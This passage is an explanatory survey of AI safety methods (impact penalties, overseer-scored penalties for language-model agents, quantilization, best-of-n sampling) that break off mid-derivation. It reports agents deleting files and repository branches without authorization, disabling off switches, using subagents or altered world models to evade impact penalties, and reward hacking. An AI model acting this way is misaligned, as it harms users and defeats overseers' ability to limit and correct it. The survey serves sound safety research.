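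The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, the second robot's position would count toward the first robot's abilities. A penalty on lost abilities is also harder to escape, because if the first robot gives away its legs, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty. Subagents therefore let an agent become more powerful than the penalty allows, but not weaker. Armstrong concludes that this undermines AUP more than relative reachability, since limiting power was part of AUP's purpose.

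Even without a second robot, an agent can keep its measured abilities low by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that locks its steering can go straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn toward the button. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building a machine.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people, and expected robust measures to need details of the particular environment. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. But the SafeLife agents had no second robot to program, so their results don't resolve Armstrong's objection.

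One possible fix is to make the agent's own task the only auxiliary goal. A subagent that kept the agent's measured ability low would then also limit how well the agent could do its task on its own. But the subagent could still do the task, and the agent could still avoid later penalties by doing nothing. *Appendix*, a companion to Armstrong's essay, argues that a powerful subagent has many ways to hold the agent's expected rewards steady.

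### Gains in power and changes to the world model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends keeping an agent out of positions where it could easily cause side effects, even if it hasn't caused any yet. AUP does this to some extent, because resources and influence raise the Q-values of many auxiliary goals. Relative reachability does not, because it penalizes only losses. Naiff and Goel argue that a sufficiently powerful agent could transform the world and receive almost no penalty, because it could still reach nearly every state it could reach before.

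AUP's protection against gains in power is limited too. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but says the thesis offers no reliable method for preventing agents from seeking power.

Naiff and Goel also point out that the agent's own world model determines both the baseline and the predicted effects. The agent therefore has an incentive to change its model so that its plans appear harmless. They consider this worse than ordinary reward tampering, because a lower measured impact would free the agent to pursue its real goals in the world.

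An accurate model causes a different problem. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement can eventually change the weather, so an agent that predicts in great detail finds that every action has a large impact. A high λ then keeps it from acting at all, while a λ low enough to allow harmless actions may also allow real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, since many small disturbances would then average out, but they knew of no implementation.

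### Which goals, and whose options

The choice of auxiliary goals can decide whether the agent acts. In the earlier example, the agent refrained at λ = 1. Suppose the designer adds a second auxiliary goal whose Q-value is 30 whether or not the agent acts. The penalty is still 4, but the scale rises to 40, so the scaled penalty falls to 0.1 and the agent acts, although its effect on the first goal is the same. Goals unrelated to the likely side effects can therefore reduce the scaled penalty.

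A penalty based on random goals also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It would choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass instead of the harm it does.

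A designer could choose more relevant goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent to handle vases, to clean and to make products with the factory's equipment. The designer could then use the Q-values from that training to penalize damage to any of these things in a later job. Turner's thesis gives a principle for choosing these goals by treating the problem as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later. Until then, the agent should act to do well on average over the objectives that people might plausibly give it. Both ideas help, but designers still have to say roughly what matters, which is part of the work that the penalty was meant to avoid.

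*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AUP protects only the agent's own future options. If a trading program bankrupts a distant company without changing what the program can do later, the penalty may be close to zero. The SafeLife researchers likewise acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary Q-values.

Later designs keep some of AUP's choices and drop others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes. This suits an agent that should be free to help others, but penalizing losses alone also let the gridworld agent disable its off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a form of AUP among its ranked utility functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*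 (2026) replaces the auxiliary Q-values with an overseer's scores.

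## Impact penalties on a language model's candidate actions

A language-model agent has no auxiliary Q-values from which to compute AUP's penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati keep the form of the penalty but have other models score each action the agent proposes. They also replace AUP's fixed penalty weight λ with one that rises after harm and falls after harmless actions.

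### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent proposes a few actions and gives each one a utility U, its own estimate of how useful the action would be. The list always includes a conservative baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or asking the user. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, then score every action on the list. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, the penalty is

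Δ(s, a) = Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a)

and chooses the baseline if it ties for first place. The program then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and adjusts the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. After enough harmless rounds, λ could fall below zero and turn the penalty into a bonus, so one version of the rule stops λ at zero.

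Suppose an office assistant has to free up space on a shared drive, and two overseers rate the safety of its options from 0 to 10:

| Action | Utility | Scores | Penalty Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user (baseline) | 2 | 9 and 9 | 0 |
| Archive old files | 5 | 8 and 9 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Delete old files | 9 | 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The same choice comes up in every round. Deleting always destroys something a colleague needed, which is a loss of 1, and the other actions do no harm. λ starts at 0.3, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

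| Round | λ | Ask | Archive | Delete | Choice | Loss | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 4.70 | 6.90 | Delete | 1 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4.25 | 3.75 | Archive | 0 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2 | 4.30 | 4.10 | Archive | 0 | 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 |

In round 4, deleting is worth 4.45 and archiving 4.35, so the assistant deletes files again. Each loss raises λ by 0.45 and each harmless round lowers it by 0.05, so from then on the assistant deletes files once every ten rounds, which is the 10% that the designer allowed.

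### The long-run guarantee

Adding up the adjustments shows that after n rounds the average loss equals α plus the total rise in λ divided by ηn. The average can therefore stay above α only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches a threshold λ̄, the baseline beats every other action in every state, and the baseline does no harm, so λ stops rising. Overman and Bayati conclude that

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

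This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. In the example, λ̄ is 3 because archiving has a utility 3 higher than asking and a penalty of 1. After 100 rounds, the bound is 0.1 + 6.4/100 = 0.164, and the assistant's average is 0.11.

The guarantee has three main conditions: the baseline must be harmless, the program must be able to observe losses, and the threshold must be finite. To meet the last condition, Overman and Bayati assume finite sets of states and actions, and a positive penalty for every action except the baseline.

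A finite threshold can still be too high to help. If the overseers hardly distinguished deleting from asking, so that Δ was only 0.01, λ would have to reach 700 before the assistant preferred to ask. That would take more than 1,500 losses.

The second condition can be relaxed somewhat. Random errors in the observed losses average out over time, and a delay of up to D rounds adds at most D/n to the bound. But if the errors are consistently biased, for example because colleagues fail to report half of the lost files, the true rate of loss can stay above the target indefinitely.

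### Results in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as deception and stealing. Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the roughly five actions available at each step, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored those actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

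| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. In both games the rate slightly exceeded the 5% target, which the bound allows after only 100 steps. With a 15% target, the agent lost no reward in the first game but about a fifth of it in the second, where unethical play evidently earned more reward. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and its counts determined the baseline and the loss, so the results omit any violation it missed. In software-engineering experiments, the rate of harmful choices also stayed near its target, though the agent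 completed fewer tasks.

### What changed in the move from AUP

An adjustable λ works better than a fixed one. In a gridworld where the risk of harm rose and fell with the seasons, the method that adjusts λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed λ. Their violation rates were nearly the same (22.9% and 22.5%). The researchers designed this world to bring out the difference, but the risks a real agent faces also change over time.

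AUP's Q-values estimated what the agent could achieve after an action, whereas an overseer scores the action as it looks now. If the office assistant gave itself administrator rights, AUP's penalty would rise because those rights help with many goals. An overseer would object only if it recognized why the rights mattered. But an overseer can also consider harm to other people, which AUP could miss.

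Like AUP, the new penalty counts gains as well as losses, but a gain in a safety score just means the action looks safer than the baseline. If the assistant could back up the drive first and both overseers scored that action 10, the penalty for backing up would be 2, twice the penalty for archiving.

As in WebDreamer, the penalty can only rank actions that the model proposes. Including a harmless baseline in the list of candidates ensures that the agent never has to pick the least bad of several harmful actions. But if the model never proposes archiving, a high λ only makes the assistant ask, and the overseers can't suggest a better plan. They also score one step at a time, so they may approve steps that are harmful only in combination.

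### Rare catastrophes

Multiplying the bound by n gives a limit on the total loss, which in the example is 0.1n + 6.4. Even with a target of zero, the guarantee would allow up to six losses. The designer could avoid this by starting λ at 3.5, the highest value the theorem permits. But with a target of zero, λ would then never fall, and the assistant would always ask. With any higher target, λ falls during periods without losses until the assistant tries something harmful.

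That is acceptable for mistakes that people can correct, but a catastrophe may leave no later rounds to bring the average down. The rule responds only after the harm is done, and a single loss raises λ by at most η, however bad the outcome. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and describe it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

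Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the figure doesn't capture harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

### Side effects in office tasks

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database.

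*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such overreach with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorized, and a program counted any other change as a side effect. An agent might be asked to cancel one meeting, for example, and cancel the whole series. Eleven models from early 2026 or before attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in all:

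- They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.
- The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and 8.4% otherwise.
- The best model made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of runs and the worst in 25.9%, although both achieved the goal in roughly 85% to 90% of runs.

Comparing changes with the user's authorization avoids AUP's difficulty in choosing a baseline, but somebody has to write a list of authorized changes for each task. The comparison also measures whether a change was permitted rather than whether it does harm. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to archive one file and then delete everything in the folder. It did so without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made. A list that followed the instruction literally would include this deletion.

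Running each task once may also miss problems. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that agents do damage only intermittently, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it on another attempt.

### Which actions an agent can undo

Relative reachability measured whether an agent could still get back to other states. *POLAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls by searching for other calls that would reverse them. A call with an exact inverse gets the full score for its type. If another call can only partly compensate for it, the score falls in proportion to what is lost, so a refund that returns 80% of a payment would earn 80% of the full score. Calls that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability, also sorts agents' actions into classes of reversibility.

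Such scores need no Q-values, but they can miss part of the harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* describes an agent that changes a company's systems without the required approval from a review board. The agent can reset the database entry, but that doesn't make the change authorized.

Reversing an action also requires someone to notice it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated tests in which tools returned incomplete results, but replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one condition, four of the 13 agents became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted informed the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A lower penalty for reversible actions could therefore encourage changes that nobody knows to reverse.

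*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has acted, no improvement to its model or prompt can make that action easier to undo. It proposes changing the tools instead, for example by adding ways to reverse their effects or by postponing irreversible steps. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets tool makers label a tool as destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory.

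### Penalties in training and checks at run time

Developers can also apply a penalty while they train the agent. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewards a successful outcome and uses a program to penalize specific bad actions, such as destructive commands. Li and Shi trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to carry out tasks on a command line. It averaged 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on the outcome alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't simply become passive. But both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance.

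When Li and Shi used the penalty without the reward for success, the agent stopped completing tasks in every training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violations. The AUP agent in SafeLife had similarly stopped moving when λ was high. Li and Shi's method also requires developers to list the bad actions in advance, which general impact penalties were meant to avoid.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model to avoid one specific side effect, undoing users' edits. Simulated users edited files while the model was working on them, and the model was rewarded for leaving those edits in place. It scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for its predecessor. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

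The harness can block a dangerous action at run time until someone confirms it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent produced evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule that required evidence, without blocking any actions, reduced it almost as much, to 13.2%. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a prompt that required confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of goals they achieved also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

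People also approve many requests without reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of a coding agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. To compare it with human review, a research company slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

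## Quantilization

Quantilization limits how far an agent's choices can depart from those of a source that people already trust. It does not measure harm, whereas an impact penalty needs a measure of how much each action changes the world. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the best action. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its utility function counts only winnings, it might crash the market to increase them.

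A q-quantilizer needs a utility function U and a base distribution D, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. It chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best actions until together they account for a fraction q of D's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

An action that the agent keeps has probability D(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0, except that an action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. The agent imitates D when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer over the actions that D allows as q approaches 0.

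### How much harm can grow

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so the expected cost can't rise by more than that factor either:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q

In a simple example, 1,000 equally likely actions have utilities from 1 to 1,000. The action with the highest utility does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the others do none.

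| Agent | Chooses among | Expected utility | Expected cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | All 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Best 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | Best 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | Best 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The designer doesn't need to know which action is the costly one. If it had ranked last, neither quantilizer would ever have chosen it. But the best value of q depends on the costs. Here, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 45 units of utility and 90 of cost. If all the actions had nearly the same utility, imitation would be best, since the agent would gain almost nothing by departing from D. Farquhar and colleagues list quantilization as a possible remedy for reward hacking, but say its main shortcoming is that it is hard to tell when an agent is doing "good enough".

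Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection gets more utility. If a rule makes one action 20 times as likely as it was under D, and all the hidden cost falls on that action, the expected cost rises 20-fold. So a rule that guarantees at most a tenfold rise, wherever the costs fall, must give every action at most ten times its probability under D. The 0.1-quantilizer gets the most utility under this cap because it raises the best action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left.

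The result assumes that hidden costs are never negative, that their average under D is small, and that the designer knows nothing else about them. A designer who knew that all the harm came from deleting files could forbid deletion and maximize over the remaining actions.

### When hidden effects can also be good

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when these assumptions change. An action's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where I covers everything the utility function omits. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the average of I over them is at least −k. In other words, teachers may leave a requirement out of the utility function, but then they have to show it in how they act. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on the values I can take:

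| Hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never better than c | Quantilization | E_Q[U] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q |
| Never worse than −c, but no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0. In that setting, if k is 1 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer can lose at most 10 from hidden effects. Raising c to 2 increases that maximum by 18, because good effects in some demonstrations can now offset worse harms in others, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful demonstrations.

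The guarantee does not hold without a limit on c. Suppose that plant operators often check a valve whose failure would be disastrous, and that the utility function assigns no value to checking it. They also sometimes take a shortcut that is nearly as dangerous as the check is valuable. Their behavior is fine on average, but a quantilizer might take the shortcut more often and skip the check. An agent with wide freedom to act could well have this problem. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

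### Three games with flawed rewards

Carey tested quantilization on three games in which the agent's reward was only a proxy for the real aim.

| Game | Human runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Length of run plus distance | Leaned and fell over |
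| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate those runs. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

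In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds in all three games only for the optimizer.

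Video Pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true reward, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee covers the exact quantilizer, while the trained network only approximates it from a sample of runs. At q = 0.01, that sample was only about 38 runs for Hopper and about four for Video Pinball.

Hopper also had a more useful proxy, because the people who leaned further forward tended to do better. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyzes training an agent to imitate only the runs that pass some test. The two factors in its formula for the effect of a proxy test are how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of passing and the correlation, across actions, between advantage under the proxy and advantage under the real aim. If the correlation is negative, imitating the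 selected runs makes the agent worse than the people it learned from.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a related agent in a gridworld. The agent explores, picks a random tile from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays on it. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while the good tiles were worth 0.9. A Q-learning agent settled on the false tile and averaged at most 0.03 in true reward. With the threshold at 0.8, the randomizing agent averaged 0.05 with one good tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the average with one good tile to 0.38.

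Individual runs vary widely around these averages because an agent that happens to pick the false tile stays there. The method works when good options greatly outnumber bad ones that look good. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, if at most 0.1% of states show false rewards, high true rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state.

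### Tasks with many steps

The 1/q limit applies to a single choice. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1. Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by up to 10, so the whole sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under D. If a harmful plan needs one particular action at each step, and each has probability 0.1 under D, a person would carry out the plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the harmful action has the highest utility at every step, the quantilizer carries out the plan with certainty.

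The problem is milder when the steps don't affect one another and their harms add up. Each step's expected harm then rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. But this bound doesn't cover multi-step reward hacking, the problem MONA targets, because there the harm depends on how the steps combine.

A designer could keep the limit for the whole run at 10 by setting q to about 0.89 at each of the 20 steps, since (1/0.89)²⁰ ≈ 10. The agent would then reject only the worst 11% of its options at each step, which is little better than imitation.

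The designer could instead have the agent sample complete plans from D and pick one from the top tenth. This restores the original limit, but the gain in performance is small. If each step succeeds half the time under D, independently of the others, an average 20-step plan has 10 successful steps and a plan from the top tenth has about 13.9. Quantilizing each step at 0.1 would give 20 successes. About one plan in a million does that well, so the agent would have to sample roughly a million plans to find one, and its world model would have to predict all 20 steps of each. Selecting such rare plans would also loosen the limit on harm to a factor of a million.

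Everitt and colleagues describe another difficulty with sampling whole policies. If one state shows a falsely high reward and many routes lead to it, most of the high-scoring policies may lead to that state, and choosing among them at random then offers no protection. They propose requiring that the policies get their rewards from separate states. But this means estimating the value of every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state), and they call the procedure unsuitable for practical use.

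If harm depends only on which states occur, a planner with a complete model of a small Markov decision process can use a method that needs less computation. It can limit how much more often each state occurs than under the base behavior, then use linear programming to find the best policy within that limit. Few real tasks come with such a model. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that people could build, though best-of-n sampling and KL penalties do something similar in language models.

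### A few bits of optimization

Selecting from the top fraction q of a distribution takes about log₂(1/q) bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = 0.000001. One objection is therefore that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to that many bits. Such a limit may not make an optimizer safe, because a short command can start a powerful program.

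The argument compares a 2⁻ⁿ-quantilizer with an optimizer limited to about n bits. Suppose a pseudorandom generator lists actions drawn from D. An action from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction will probably appear within a few times 2ⁿ draws, so the optimizer can specify that action's position in about n bits and do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if D consists of random programs, each n-bit program has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q that small must choose a program that ranks at least as high as the best n-bit program.

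The converse fails if D comes from people, because a short program that a person would almost never run has a tiny probability under D. If people steer the warehouse robot by remote control and deliver the box half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their runs always delivers it. It uses two bits to select among things that people do, which is much less alarming than using two bits to select among arbitrary programs. The objection still applies when q is very small. With 20 bits, the agent can pick out a one-in-a-million human action, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm.

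*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some support to the general idea of limiting optimization. It proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. With any smaller number of bits, some proxy still lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on the status quo. These bits measure what the designer has communicated, not how selective the agent is, and the theorem doesn't determine how to set a quantilizer's q.

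### What the base distribution contains

The bound is a multiple of whatever harm is already in D. If people doing a job cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in 100. Designers can reduce this risk by using demonstrations they have checked or by choosing a larger q, but they can't remove a danger that nobody has recognized.

The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer builds a maximizer as a subagent. An agent that only has to reach some level of utility might reach it by building one. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer would be bizarre under its base distribution. That is plausible if the distribution is drawn from office clerks, but for machine learning engineers, launching a program that optimizes something would be an ordinary action.

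Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents other than maximizers also tend to keep their options open. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and later end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires survival. Their theorem extends this kind of count to agents that choose at random, agents that accept anything above a threshold, and quantilizers.

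For quantilizers, though, the theorem assumes that the base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes, which removes the main safeguard. Suppose D instead gives immediate death a probability of 0.98 and the other two outcomes 0.01 each. A 0.5-quantilizer can then at most double the probability of survival, to 0.04, under any of the six assignments. The count also treats all the assignments alike, as Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown did, so Thorstad's objection to that argument applies here too.

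If people in the agent's position would disable a shutdown switch in one run out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans disables it in at most one out of 1,000, however much utility it would gain. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to shutdown. But the one-in-10,000 figure has to come from people in comparable situations, and human demonstrators rarely work in situations where a switch could shut them down.

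## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties compared with quantilization

A quantilizer needs a base distribution it can sample from, and every language model provides one. Developers already use two methods that favor high-scoring outputs while staying near such a distribution. Best-of-n sampling generates several responses at run time and picks the highest-scoring one. A KL penalty, which developers subtract from the reward in reinforcement learning, discourages the trained model from moving away from a reference model.

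### The limit in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A response y that has probability π₀(y) under the reference model has at most an n · π₀(y) chance of being among the n, so best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer, and neither can raise the expected harm more than tenfold, however the reward model scores responses.

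The exact distribution comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If each response is rare, best-of-10 sampling makes the top response ten times as likely, a 90th-percentile response about 3.9 times as likely, and a median response 0.02 times as likely. The table compares these factors with those of a 0.1-quantilizer.

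| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any response's probability | 10 times | 10 times |
| Chance of a response from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| Average percentile of the response | 91 | 95 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 1.40 | 2.30 |

For n = 10, the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n = 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. For q = 0.1, the quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q) = 2.30, because every response it keeps is exactly ten times as likely. So the quantilizer gets better responses under the same limit, as Taylor's optimality proof implies, but departs further from the reference model on average.

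Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the probability of each response is much smaller than 1/n², which is usual for long texts.

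A developer who wants something closer to a quantilizer can draw 1,000 responses and pick at random from the best 100. A given response appears 1,000 · π₀(y) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1% chance of selection, so the response's probability is still at most 10 times π₀(y). But this takes 100 times as many samples as best-of-10. There is no established way to build the same behavior into a model's weights. Someone replying in the comments on a proposal for risk-averse AI, published in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n also shares the quantilizer's problem with long tasks if it chooses separately at every step.

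### Reward hacking as n grows

The limit is loose when n is large. Suppose one response in 1,000 is flawed, and the reward model scores flawed responses above all others. Best-of-10 returns a flawed response about 1% of the time, and best-of-512 does so about 40% of the time.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on three sets of reasoning problems. They sampled up to 512 answers to each problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell. Their remedy, called caution, lowers the score of unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is larger on unfamiliar answers, so at run time they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

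The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

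Using caution alone, which means ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer, worked best on two of the three sets, the ones on which Yu and colleagues had not trained the second network. On these problems the reward model made the choice worse, so the results are good evidence that caution helps with a weak reward model but weaker evidence that it helps with a strong one. Caution could also lead to rejecting an answer that is unusual because it is very good.

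Another remedy is to stop at the right n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for steady improvement as well as a rise followed by a fall. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the peak if there is one. It needs true scores for a set of examples as well as the reward model's scores, so it works for faults that people can recognize when they check an answer.

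The program can also choose less greedily with soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this reduces the damage from overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. A response still has to appear among the n draws, so soft best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. These remedies mostly aim to improve answers on average. Keeping n small matters more than refining the score when the concern is a rare catastrophe that nobody has seen in testing.

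### What a KL penalty aims at

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r(y) is the reward for response y, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence. Adding a little probability to response y changes the total at the rate

r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β

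At the best policy this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

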